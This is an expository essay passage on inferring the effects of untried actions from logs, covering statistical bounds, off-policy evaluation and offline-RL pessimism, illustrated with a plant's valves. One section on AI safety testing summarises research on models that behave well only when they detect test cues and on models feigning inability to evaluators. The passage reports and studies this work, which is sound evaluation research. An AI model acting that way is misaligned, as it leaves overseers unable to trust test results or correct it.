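The rule also assumes that a disaster would have appeared in the record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical trials with "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A 27-year record from one plant and a one-day record from 10,000 plants contain the same number of openings, but only the first can reveal damage that takes twenty years to develop. The owners must also count the plants that failed. If a burst destroys a plant along with its records, every surviving log will be clean, however dangerous the valve is.

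### What counts as the same action

No two mornings at the plant are exactly alike, because the temperature varies and the pipes age. If the analyst treats every such difference as a new situation, each action in the log has had one trial and tomorrow's action has had none. Ignoring the differences gives 10,000 trials, but the upper limit then applies only to the average risk across mornings like those in the log.

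That average can be low even when disaster is certain under some conditions. Suppose valve A is harmless except when a hard frost coincides with high pressure, when it always bursts the pipes. If those conditions occur on one morning in 5,000, the overall rate is 2 in 10,000, below the limit, and a 10,000-day log has a 14% chance of containing no such morning. At a second plant further north, where the conditions occur once a month, the owners should expect a burst within weeks.

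The rule of three therefore works even if mornings never repeat exactly, as long as past and future mornings are random draws from the same mix of situations. If that mix changes, even a very long record can be irrelevant.

Statisticians can also estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a naturalist has recorded 10,000 animal sightings and 12 species appear only once, the estimated chance that the next animal will belong to a species not yet seen is 12 in 10,000.

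*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to failures of AI systems. Its method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next use will reveal a kind of failure not seen in testing. Developers can check the limit after every test and stop once it is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit would lose its guarantee if used this way, because each extra check is another chance to stop too early.

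A developer who uses this method needs a rule for deciding when two failures are of the same kind. For example, they might count as the same if one fix would prevent both. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of an unseen failure eventually falls to zero if the system's possible outputs are countable, meaning that one could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Without that condition it may never fall. An analyst who treats every exact temperature as a separate situation will find a new one every morning. Rounding to the nearest degree solves this, but only by assuming that valve A is equally safe at all temperatures that round to the same number. (A milder assumption is smoothness, which limits how much the effect can change between similar situations.)

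### Safety tests of AI models

Before releasing an AI model, developers give it many prompts and check its responses for harmful behaviour. The record of these tests is a log. The prompts correspond to the choice of valve, and the model corresponds to the unknown environment, because it determines what follows each prompt. The gap is every condition that nobody tested.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change our minds. Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts in a test set, and we want to know whether its rate of harmful responses is 1% or half that. The clean result reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is only 1.3. Even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1 in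 70,000. Tests of this size can therefore provide good evidence about common harms but very little about rare catastrophes.

A skilled search for failures can be more informative than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing procedure would produce a harmful response from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such attempt finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model responded harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one to 1 in 2,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to lower the odds as much. But the calculation requires an estimate of how often the procedure would succeed against a dangerous model, which is hard to obtain for a danger nobody has seen.

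Published results do not always include enough information for such calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported failure rate of 0% means little unless readers know how many tests there were and how the testers selected them. Repeating one task thirty times also does not produce thirty independent trials.

We can learn something from tests in which nothing went wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to the much larger number of queries a model will receive in use. The extrapolation depends on past queries being representative of future ones.

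A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses models whose behaviour can depend on cues associated with testing, such as a standard form of instructions. Its main theorem is that if two possible models behave identically throughout the tests but differently elsewhere, no test of behaviour can determine which one the developer has. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability, because one model may follow the intended norms everywhere while the other follows them only in tests.

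The proof is essentially the two-environment argument with models in place of environments. It assumes that the tests cover a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to the cues, and that such a pair of models is possible. The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The cues explain why testing more prompts may not help, because a model that can recognise tests could pass a million of them as easily as a thousand.

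In a simulation from the same paper, an agent has to cross a grid without touching lava. Guardrails are always visible in the tests but appear only half the time in use. One version of the agent avoids the lava everywhere, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, both fail about 0.01% of the time. In use, the careful agent fails 0.02% of the time and the other 48%. The rule of three would not reveal this risk, because the test runs were not drawn from the conditions of use.

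Santos-Grueiro does not claim that models which pass tests are deceptive, or that testing is useless. The paper shows that a small language model can learn to switch its behaviour when told in its instructions that it is being tested. But the model was explicitly trained to do this, so the result is little evidence about whether models would learn it on their own. The model also gave the intended response only 16% of the time when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, so varied tests could have exposed the switch.

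Making tests harder to recognise weakens the theorem's assumptions. Santos-Grueiro proves that the less information the cues carry about whether a model is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and use. When tests and real use are equally likely, a cue that always reveals a test carries 0.69 nats (natural units of information). If the cues carry only 0.0002 nats, the probability of any given response can differ by at most 2 percentage points between tests and use. That may be acceptable for minor faults but is far too much for a catastrophe. For this bound to guarantee a difference of no more than 3 in 10,000, the cues would have to carry less than a ten-millionth of a nat.

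Evaluators can also record a model's internal activity, which could distinguish two models that give the same responses but may compute them differently. Santos-Grueiro recommends collecting this evidence but does not claim that existing tools are adequate. Such evidence would be like vibrations in the plant's pipes that reveal that valve B is dangerous while only valve A is open.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, identifies a limit to both approaches. If a model can make finer distinctions than its evaluator, it can also respond as if it could not. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model can distinguish two things, but they cannot show that it can't unless one assumes the model is cooperating. Similarly, if an instrument for reading a model's internal activity gives the same reading for two states, that reading cannot rule out either of them. Evaluators need an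 instrument that can separate the states that matter, and grounds for thinking that those states predict what the model will do in untested conditions.

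## What extra assumptions and other evidence can establish

People often predict the results of untried actions. An engineer knows roughly what load a new bridge will bear before anyone drives across it, and a language model can often give a good answer to a question nobody has asked before. This seems to contradict the claim that a log cannot show what an untried action does.

The two-environment proof allows such predictions only from someone who has already ruled out some of the environments that fit the data. The engineer assumes that steel in the new bridge will behave as it does in existing ones. In an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, every observation so far fits both the hypothesis that green objects will stay green and the hypothesis that they will turn blue at some future date. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes that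 a scientist who understands colour in terms of the electromagnetic spectrum, and assumes that physical properties are stable, can reasonably expect green objects to stay green. The prediction depends on that assumption, since the observations fit both hypotheses.

Manski also proposes a "law of decreasing credibility", by which a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger. The plant's owners therefore need to know how much each assumption narrows the possible results of opening valve B, and whether the log could disprove it.

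### Worst-case bounds

One of the weakest useful assumptions is that rewards lie between known limits. Suppose that L is 9 and that valve B could yield anything from −9 to 1. The owner's proposal to open B one day in ten then has a value between

- 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × (−9) = −0.45 and
- 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

The width of this range is the probability of the novel action, 0.1, times the difference between its highest and lowest possible payoffs, 10. If the owner opens B only one day in a hundred, the range shrinks to between 0.405 and 0.505. If the owner opens it every day, the range is −9 to 1, the same as it would be without the log.

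Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind for the effects of treatments in 1990. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) emphasises that they remain valid when hidden common causes influence the choice of action. In the earlier example with the unrecorded light, the operators open valve B on half of all days and always receive 1 when they do. Nobody knows what B would have yielded on the other days, so opening it every day is worth at least 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−9) = −4 and at most 1.

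These ranges are often wide. Of the 20 heart patients in the earlier example, 7 of the 13 who had transplants died, as did 3 of the 7 who did not. If all 20 had had transplants, between 7 and 14 would have died. If none had, between 3 and 16 would have died. Transplants could therefore lower the death rate by as much as 45 percentage points or raise it by as much as 55. With two actions and no further assumptions, such a range always includes zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the bounds as often uninteresting in practice because they tend to include zero, but powerful when combined with other assumptions.

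Long sequences make the problem worse. Cornish and colleagues show that the width of the bounds on a plan's result, as a fraction of the full payoff range, equals the probability that the logged actions depart from the plan. If doctors follow each step of a ten-step treatment plan with probability 0.8, independently, they complete it only 11% of the time, so the bounds are 89% as wide as they would be with no data. The bounds can be narrower for a subgroup, such as patients whose early readings make doctors very likely to follow the plan.

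Researchers often avoid wide ranges by assuming that missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It also would not help with valve B, which has no recorded outcomes.

The owners can use the log to disprove the assumed limits only for actions it contains. If valve A once yielded −12, they would know that −9 was not a floor for the whole plant. If they set the floor for valve B at −1,000 instead, the lower bound for opening B one day in ten falls from −0.45 to −99.55. When the concern is a catastrophe, the floor for an untried action is usually unknown.

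### Smoothness

Similar situations often lead to similar results. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) uses this idea to derive bounds, assuming that the average reward for an action changes by at most λ per unit of distance between situations.

Suppose the operators did sometimes open valve B, but only on mornings at 10 °C, when the average reward was 0.2, and at 20 °C, when it was 0.6. The owners want to open it at 14 °C and 26 °C as well. They assume the average reward changes by at most 0.05 per degree.

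- At 14 °C, the records from 10 °C allow 0.2 ± 0.2, or 0 to 0.4. The records from 20 °C allow 0.6 ± 0.3, or 0.3 to 0.9. Both limits apply, so the average reward is between 0.3 and 0.4.
- At 26 °C, the records from 20 °C again allow 0.3 to 0.9. The records from 10 °C allow −0.6 to 1, which adds nothing.

If the new mornings are split evenly between the two temperatures, opening valve B on all of them is worth between 0.3 and 0.65 a day.

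For larger problems, Khan and colleagues use two linear programs, which minimise or maximise a sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the average rewards in each situation. One program finds the lowest value the target policy could have if every logged situation keeps its estimated average and the averages of any two situations differ by at most λ times the distance between them. The other finds the highest value under the same constraints.

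With n situations, a general-purpose solver could need on the order of n⁵ steps. Khan and colleagues prove that about n² steps are enough, because limits between missing situations never tighten the bounds. For example, a limit that runs from 20 °C to 30 °C by way of 26 °C is no tighter than the direct one. The solver can therefore use the tightest limit from any logged situation, as in the valve calculation. With enough data, the result approaches the narrowest bounds that the assumption allows.

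Khan and colleagues tested the method in two studies that combined real data with simulated decisions. One used 1,299 records from a standard dataset on yeast, each with eight measurements and one of four labels. An action was a guess at the label, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. The target policy chose labels at random according to a fitted model's probabilities. The behaviour policy did the same, except that it never chose a label with a probability below 5%.

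| Assumption | Coverage, 1,000 entries | Coverage, 5,000 entries | Coverage, 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards between 0 and 1 only | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| Also λ = 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| Also λ = 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |

Coverage here means how often the interval contained the true value or came within 0.01 of it. Coverage collapsed at λ = 2 because rewards in the longest logs usually changed faster than λ = 2 allowed, which left no interval to report. With 5,000 entries, the logs were consistent with λ = 2 in 99.5% of trials, so a false smoothness assumption can go undetected even in a fairly long log. The safer-looking λ = 5 is also a very weak assumption in this dataset, since when two cases differ by 0.2 on a single measurement, the reward for one places no limit on the reward for the other.

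The other study used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen the featured article at random. Khan and colleagues kept only the visits that fitted a more selective policy, which showed a restricted set of promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that applied the restriction to fewer users, which left between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points without support. With λ = 1, the intervals were 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds when 4.3% of the points lacked support, and 73.5% narrower when 16.8% did. Compared with the full random data, a fitted model used without bounds overestimated how often people would click.

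Khan and colleagues recommend working backwards from the decision instead of choosing λ in advance. For example, one of the policies would have a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as λ was no more than 0.5. A manager who needs that rate can ask whether a λ of 0.5 or less is plausible.

The log can rule out values of λ that are too small, but it cannot show that a value is large enough. In the valve example, the average reward rises by 0.4 over ten degrees, so λ must be at least 0.04 per degree. But λ could be far higher at temperatures missing from the log. If valve B bursts the pipes below freezing, its reward at −1 °C is −9, but the assumed limit of 0.05 would put that reward between −0.35 and 0.75. Many catastrophes involve a sudden change of this kind.

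The method also needs some record of the action. At the plant as first described, the operators have never opened valve B at any temperature, so there is nothing to extrapolate from. The owners would instead have to assume that outcomes vary smoothly across actions. That might be reasonable for opening the same valve 50% or 60% of the way, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two different valves.

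*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses another link between situations. Suppose the operators open valve B on some mild mornings but never on frosty ones. The log then has no examples of B being opened in frost, but it may have examples of B being opened after every kind of weather the day before. The method weights log entries by such earlier situations. Its estimate is unbiased if, for a given earlier situation and action, the error in the analyst's reward model does not depend on the current situation. The analyst can use the log to test this condition across mild mornings, but not for valve B in frost.

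### Monotonicity

Sometimes we know the direction of an effect but not its size. Bian, Wang and Qi (2024), in *A Tale of Two Cities*, study firms that set prices from past sales and have never tried some of the prices. They assume that raising a price never increases demand. Demand at an untried price must then lie between demand at the nearest tried prices above and below it. In this invented example, an airline has sold seats at only two prices:

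| Price | Seats sold per week | Weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (tried) | 50 | $5,000 |
| $120 | 30 to 50 | $3,600 to $6,000 |
| $140 (tried) | 30 | $4,200 |
| $160 | 0 to 30 | $0 to $4,800 |

A price of $120 could be better or worse than both tried prices. The log gives an upper limit on demand at $160, but the only lower limit is zero.

In practice, even demand at the tried prices is an estimate, so Bian and colleagues widen the ranges to allow for sampling error. A more distant price may then give a tighter limit than the nearest one. If the airline had charged $130 on two days and $140 on two hundred, the records at $140 might give a tighter lower limit on demand at $120.

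When stock is limited, higher demand today can mean lower total revenue. Suppose one seat is left, today's price is $120, and an unsold seat will bring in $200 tomorrow on average. If the chance of selling it today is between 40% and 70%, the expected revenue from the seat is between $144 and $168. The lower figure goes with the 70% chance, because selling today for $120 means giving up an average of $200 tomorrow.

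Bian and colleagues also used Expedia records of 179 flights from New York to Charlotte, in which one of ten price levels, 757, appeared only twice. They treated 757 as untried and used the other price levels to bound demand at that price. Average demand in the records was broadly consistent with the assumption. When a firm has only a range for demand, the price it should choose depends on how it weighs possible losses against missed gains.

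*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that assuming monotonicity can narrow the range even for an action with zero probability in the log, where worst-case bounds cannot. The log can refute monotonicity among the actions people have tried, but it cannot show that the pattern continues beyond them. For example, a higher dose of a medicine may help more until it becomes toxic, and a log of low doses would contain no sign of that change.

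Another version of the assumption is that a treatment never harms anyone. For the heart patients, this would narrow the possible effect on the death rate from between −45 and +55 percentage points to between −45 and 0. At the plant, assuming that valve B is never worse than valve A would raise valve B's lowest possible reward from −9 to 1/2, but this assumption rules out the environment the owners fear.

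### What standard estimates assume

An analyst can make an assumption about novel actions without noticing. For the policy of opening valve B one day in ten, the reweighting calculation gave an estimate of 0.45, because it in effect counted a reward of zero for valve B. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give a general formula for the resulting bias:

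bias = −(the average, over situations, of Σ π(a | s) × r(s, a))

The sum is over novel actions a, π is the target policy, and r(s, a) is the true average reward. At the plant, the bias is −0.1 × 1 = −0.1 in the good environment and −0.1 × (−9) = 0.9 in the bad one. These equal 0.45 minus the true values of 0.55 and −0.45.

Counting novel actions as zero can make the choice of policy depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from every reward, valve A yields −1/2 a day, but the estimate for always opening valve B is still 0. A learner that chooses the highest estimate would then open valve B every day. Sachdeva and colleagues give a similar example with rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad one puts 60% of its probability on novel actions. If those actions all yield −1, the bad policy's estimate is also −0.1, so a learner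 could choose it even with unlimited data.

The log shows how often the target policy takes novel actions, meaning actions missing from the log. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected importance ratio and the policy's total probability of taking novel actions add up to 1. Every day in the plant's log has a ratio of 0.9, so the proposed policy takes novel actions 10% of the time.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare several remedies:

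- **Restricting actions** means giving novel actions zero probability and scaling up the others. The owner's proposal becomes "always open A".
- **Extrapolating rewards** means filling in a value for each novel action, such as the lowest possible reward or the prediction of a regression model. If a model predicts 0.5 for valve B, the estimate for the owner's policy is 0.50, which is 0.05 too low in the good environment and 0.95 too high in the bad one.
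- **Restricting policies** means capping the total probability of novel actions. With a cap of 5%, the owner could open valve B one day in twenty.

They tested these remedies on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with ten possible labels, and on credit-card records. To create gaps, they set the behaviour policy's probability for an action to zero whenever it was below 1%. Plain reweighting did worse as more actions went missing, especially with rewards between −1 and 0. Restricting actions also did poorly. Restricting policies did well on both datasets, as did a "doubly robust" method that combines reweighting with a regression model. On the images, restricted policies had an accuracy of about 88% with 43% of actions unsupported and 85% with 81% unsupported. (The paper labels these figures as error rates, but they only make sense as accuracies.)

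When Sachdeva and colleagues gave the regression model fewer input features, the methods that relied on it became much less accurate. Restricting policies does not use such a model, so it was unaffected. However, the behaviour policies in these experiments were trained networks, and the actions they dropped were ones they already rated unlikely. Avoiding novel actions does little harm when most of them are wrong answers, but it could do much more if the operators had ignored a good valve out of habit.

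### Evidence from outside the log

The owners might learn about valve B without opening it. Drawings of the pipes could show where it leads, and a fluid-flow calculation could rule out a pressure high enough to burst them. This could narrow the range of possible rewards far more than the log can. The owners would then be relying on the drawings being up to date and the calculation including everything that matters.

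Simulators combine many assumptions of this kind. Cornish and colleagues study "digital twins", simulators designed to predict how a real process will respond to different actions. They show that logged data alone can sometimes prove such a simulator wrong but cannot certify it as correct, however much data there is. Their test checks whether the simulator's predictions fall outside worst-case bounds. In the example with the unrecorded light, opening valve B every day was worth between −4 and 1. A simulator that predicts −6 must be wrong, but simulators that predict −3 and 0.9 both pass.

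If the operators have never opened valve B, the bounds are −9 to 1, and every prediction within the assumed limits passes. Cornish and colleagues applied their test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using intensive-care records to assess how well it models sepsis. Those records contain varied treatments, so the bounds there can be informative.

The owners could also build a small copy of the plant and open valve B there. They would then see what happens in the copy, but a copy that runs at a tenth of the pressure might survive when the plant would not. Trials at the plant itself avoid this problem but put the plant in danger. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that reduces the number of such trials by using the log for actions it covers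 well and trying only the others. If a log covers 90 of 100 actions accurately enough, the method's bound on regret is at most about a third of the bound for a learner that starts without a log.

People can judge situations that have never happened, and a learner can use those judgements. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called ReQueST, in which a model trained on past data generates hypothetical courses of events and a user rates them. The agent can then learn what to avoid before it acts. Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues followed this up in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), using human contractors and a three-dimensional world. Their agent showed about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour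 as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Such ratings show how bad people think an outcome would be, but not which actions lead to it. An operator can rate a flooded plant −9 without knowing whether valve B would flood it. That prediction has to come from the model that generates the scenarios. Rahtz and colleagues trained their model on safe human behaviour, so it had to extrapolate to depict accidents.

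### Priors and pretrained models

A Bayesian prior assigns a probability to each possible environment, so it always gives some answer about valve B. If an owner gives the good environment a probability of p, the expected reward from B is p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9. This is higher than valve A's 1/2 only if p is above 95%. An owner who is 97% confident expects more from B, while one who is 93% confident expects more from A. Reading the log changes neither owner's confidence, so it can't settle their disagreement.

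A prior can also link the two valves. Suppose a new owner thinks there is an 80% chance that they work identically. After learning from the log that valve A yields 1/2, the owner thinks there is an 80% chance that valve B does too. The log has changed the owner's prediction about valve B, but the owner cannot use it to test whether 80% was reasonable.

A preference for simple explanations has a similar effect, because it may seem simpler to suppose that valve B works like valve A than that it has a peculiar fault. Manski cites researchers in several fields, including artificial intelligence, who recommend choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. He knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he argues that a decision maker need not choose just one hypothesis. An owner who chooses only one gets a single prediction for valve B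 and overlooks how much harm a mistake could do.

Large pretrained models can bring in real evidence as well as preferences of this kind. If a model's training text includes accident reports about valves like B, the model may contain information that the owners lack, which in effect gives it a larger log. The two-environment proof applies to that log too, so the model cannot distinguish between environments that would have produced the same training text and plant records. A confident answer might reflect relevant accident reports or only the way the network happens to generalise, and we cannot tell which from the confidence alone.

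We can test how well a person or model generalises. Suppose a model predicted the effects of 200 actions before anyone tried them and was right every time. By the rule of three, its error rate for predictions of that kind is probably below 1.5%. Much of our trust in engineers rests on records like this. But such a record includes only actions that someone was willing to try, so if people avoid the actions that seem most dangerous, it will contain few tests of predictions about them.

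## Whether ignorance is a reason to avoid an action

The owners must choose a valve every morning, whether or not they can predict what valve B would do. They can't conclude that they should leave it closed just because nobody knows what it does. They also need a decision rule, which is a way of choosing between actions with uncertain results. Several reasonable rules exist, and they lead to different choices.

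### Three rules for one valve

Suppose the owners choose a policy for a single morning. Valve A yields 1/2, and valve B yields 1 in the good environment and −L in the bad one. The policy opens valve B with probability p.

One owner follows maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst-case payoff. In the bad environment, the policy is worth 1/2 − p(1/2 + L). This is highest when p is 0, so this owner never opens valve B, for any L of 0 or more.

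Another owner wants the smallest worst-case regret. The regret is (1 − p)/2 in the good environment and p(1/2 + L) in the bad one. Raising p lowers one and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

(1 − p)/2 = p(1/2 + L), which gives p = 0.5/(1 + L)

If L is 0, this owner tosses a coin, which achieves the regret bound of 1/4 from the two-environment argument. If L is 99, the owner opens valve B with probability 0.005.

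A Bayesian owner chooses the valve with the higher expected reward. In the earlier example, where L was 9, that was valve B only if q, the owner's probability that B is good, was above 95%. For any L, the threshold for q is (L + 0.5)/(L + 1). If L is 99, the threshold is 99.5%, so an owner who is 99% confident that valve B is good should still leave it closed, because its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

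| L | Best worst-case payoff | Smallest worst-case regret | Highest expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never open B | Open B with probability 0.5 | Open B if q is above 0.5 |
| 10 | Never open B | Open B with probability 0.045 | Open B if q is above 0.955 |
| 99 | Never open B | Open B with probability 0.005 | Open B if q is above 0.995 |
| 999,999 | Never open B | Open B with probability 0.0000005 | Open B if q is above 0.9999995 |

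The owners are equally ignorant in every row, because the log is the same for every L. When L is 0, an owner who minimises regret opens valve B half the time, and a Bayesian opens it if the odds of a good result are better than even. When L is close to a million, the first owner almost never opens it, and the Bayesian opens it only if almost certain of a good result. The reason for caution is therefore the size of the possible loss.

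The size of the possible gain matters too, except under maximin. If L is 99 but a good valve B would yield 100, a maximin owner still never opens B. An owner who minimises regret opens it with probability 1/2, and a Bayesian opens it if it is even slightly more likely to be good than bad.

Maximin does not always favour the familiar action. If valve A lost 20 a day and L were 10, a maximin owner would open valve B every day. If nobody had ever opened either valve in a frost, and each might then yield anything from −10 to 1, maximin would give the owner no reason to prefer one to the other.

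### Objections to the rules

Maximin makes the decision depend entirely on the worst environment the owners treat as possible. If they add an environment in which valve B destroys the town, they must act as if it were true, however far-fetched it is. Minimising regret has a milder version of this problem, since p falls as the worst loss grows. A Bayesian can give a far-fetched environment a tiny probability, but a large enough loss in that environment can still dominate the calculation.

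Minimising regret also requires the owner to choose at random. An owner who refuses to randomise compares a worst-case regret of 1/2 for valve A with 1/2 + L for valve B, and so chooses valve A whenever L is above zero. The formula is meant for a single choice, and with L at 99, an owner who drew lots every morning would have a 63% chance of opening valve B within 200 days.

A stranger objection is that an option nobody takes can change the choice between two others. Suppose L is 0.2 and the owner does not randomise. The worst-case regret is 0.5 for valve A and 0.7 for valve B, so the owner chooses A. Now add a valve C that yields 5 in the good environment and −10 in the bad one. The worst-case regrets become 4.5 for A, 4 for B and 10.5 for C, so the owner switches to B.

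The Bayesian rule avoids these problems but needs a value for q, which the owners cannot get from the log. When L is 99, the decision depends on whether q is 99.4% or 99.6%, and few people can judge their own confidence that precisely.

All these calculations ignore what the owners would learn by opening valve B, which can justify a trial when mistakes can be undone.

### Pessimism as a guard against lucky records

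Researchers in offline reinforcement learning often use a version of maximin that they call pessimism. The learner scores each action by a low estimate of its value and chooses the action with the highest score. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain what this achieves by splitting a learner's shortfall into three parts. For a single decision, the shortfall is the sum of

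- the amount by which the learner overestimates the action it chooses,
- the amount by which it underestimates the best action,
- its estimate for the best action minus its estimate for the chosen one.

Suppose the best action is worth 0.7 and the learner estimates 0.6, while the action it chooses is worth 0.2 and it estimates 0.9. The shortfall of 0.5 is the sum of three parts: the overestimate of the chosen action (0.7), the underestimate of the best action (0.1), and the best action's estimate minus the chosen action's (−0.3). Jin and colleagues call these spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimisation error, respectively. The optimisation error is never positive if the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. In a sequence of decisions, each part adds up over the steps.

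The problem is called "spurious correlation" because the learner's choice and its errors come from the same data. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step problem in which each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If an action appears N times in the log, its average is typically off by about 1/√N. For an action fixed in advance, these errors would average out to zero. But a learner that picks the highest average tends to pick an action whose average is too high by chance. If 100 actions are all worth 0 and each appears once, the highest average will be about 2.5. With 100 records of each, it will be about 0.25.

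The remedy is to subtract a penalty from each estimate, large enough that the result, called a lower confidence bound, is very unlikely to exceed the true value. In the earlier clinic example, 60% of the 499 patients on one drug recovered, as did the only patient on another. With a penalty of 1.5/√N, where N is the number of patients who took the drug, the drugs score about 0.53 and −0.5, so the learner chooses the first drug, which has more data.

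If every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, the guarantee takes one line:

true value of chosen action ≥ its score ≥ score of best action ≥ true value of best action − 2 × penalty for best action

The shortfall is therefore at most twice the penalty for the best action. Because no score is above the true value, a lucky record for a bad action no longer matters, which removes the spurious correlation.

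Subtracting a penalty does not remove the intrinsic uncertainty, because it adds no information about the best action. At the plant, a pessimistic learner has to score valve B at −L. If valve B is good, the learner loses 1/2 per day, however long the log is. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can remove this uncertainty in general. They also show that their method comes close to the best possible worst-case guarantee when rewards and transitions are linear in known features of the situation and action.

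Under that linear assumption, even a novel action can have a small penalty. For example, if a drug's average benefit is a linear function of the dose, many records at 10 mg and 30 mg are enough to estimate accurately the benefit at 20 mg, which nobody has tried. If the assumption is false, the supposed lower bound may be higher than the true benefit. Pessimism therefore protects against novel actions only to the extent that the penalty reflects what the learner doesn't know.

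Learners that can experiment often add a bonus for uncertainty, so that they try unfamiliar actions and learn from the results. An offline learner can't learn this way during training, which is one reason to penalize uncertainty instead.

### Why optimism can do equally well

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that the usual worst-case standard does not favour pessimism. They study one-step problems in which the learner gives each action the score

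average reward in the log + α/√n

where n is the number of times the action appears. A negative α makes the learner pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and zero makes it greedy, meaning that it simply picks the best average.

If the number of records of each action is fixed and α is not too large in either direction, all three kinds of learner have the best possible worst-case regret, up to a logarithmic factor. That regret shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records of the least-tried action. A pessimist does badly when a rarely tried action is excellent, and an optimist when it is poor. In the clinic, the pessimist chooses correctly if the drug with 499 patients is better, but the log would look much the same if the drug with one patient were better.

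Xiao and colleagues then prove that no method does nearly as well on every individual problem as the best method for that problem. Any method that is optimal in one environment has regret in some other environment that is larger than necessary by an arbitrarily large factor.

Whether a pessimistic or an optimistic method does better depends on which actions people logged. Suppose a log covers some actions thoroughly and the rest barely at all. If one of the well-covered actions is good, the pessimistic method will find it, while the optimistic method may choose a bad action with few records. If the well-covered actions are all bad, the pessimistic method chooses one of them and the optimistic method chooses something better.

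Xiao and colleagues calculate how often pessimism has the better guarantee if the well-covered actions are chosen at random. With two actions, one of them well covered, it does at least half the time. With ten actions, five of them well covered, it does at least 99.6% of the time, because optimism has the better guarantee only if the log covers exactly the five worst. Similarly, in simulations, pessimism won on a growing share of problems as the number of actions rose. But people rarely choose actions at random. If the operators are skilled, the log probably covers good actions, which strengthens the case for pessimism. If they share a bad habit, optimism may usually have the better guarantee.

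Xiao and colleagues propose a finer criterion to separate the methods. It divides a learner's regret by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if the learner already knew which action was best. Pessimistic learners come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result on this criterion, while greedy and optimistic learners can do arbitrarily worse.

This result supports pessimism only for people who accept the weighting. The weighting gives little weight to a large regret when the log has few records of the best action, which is when pessimism does worst. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a characterisation of pessimism, which helps when the log contains enough information about the best action.

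Liu and colleagues make a similar allowance in recent theoretical work. They study a learner that uses the log to narrow down a set of possible value functions and must then find a policy that does well whichever one is right. They treat this choice as a game in which the learner picks a policy to keep regret low and an opponent picks an environment to make it high. The game penalizes the opponent for choosing environments whose best policies have little support in the log, so the learner doesn't have to guard equally against every opportunity it might miss. The value of this game and the error in estimating the value function together limit the learner's shortfall. With further conditions on both, Liu and colleagues obtain the first guarantees for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic method, in problems too large for a table of values.

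The tie between pessimism and optimism also depends on how much reward a bad choice can lose. Xiao and colleagues assume that every action's average reward lies between 0 and 1, so choosing a bad action can never lose more than 1 on average. They also assume that every action appears in the log at least once. Neither assumption holds at the plant. An optimist there scores valve B at 1, its best possible reward, and opens it every day, even if L is a million.

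### Prices nobody has tried

Pricing is a useful test case for caution, because a bad price usually costs some revenue but does no lasting damage. Bian and colleagues compare a pessimistic seller, who maximises worst-case revenue, with an "opportunistic" one, who minimises worst-case regret. As before, they assume that raising a price never increases demand.

The airline in the earlier example sold 50 seats a week at $100 and 30 at $140. Suppose it is also considering $130, at which it would sell between 30 and 50 seats.

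| Price | Weekly revenue | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (tried) | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| $130 | $3,900 to $6,500 | $1,100 |
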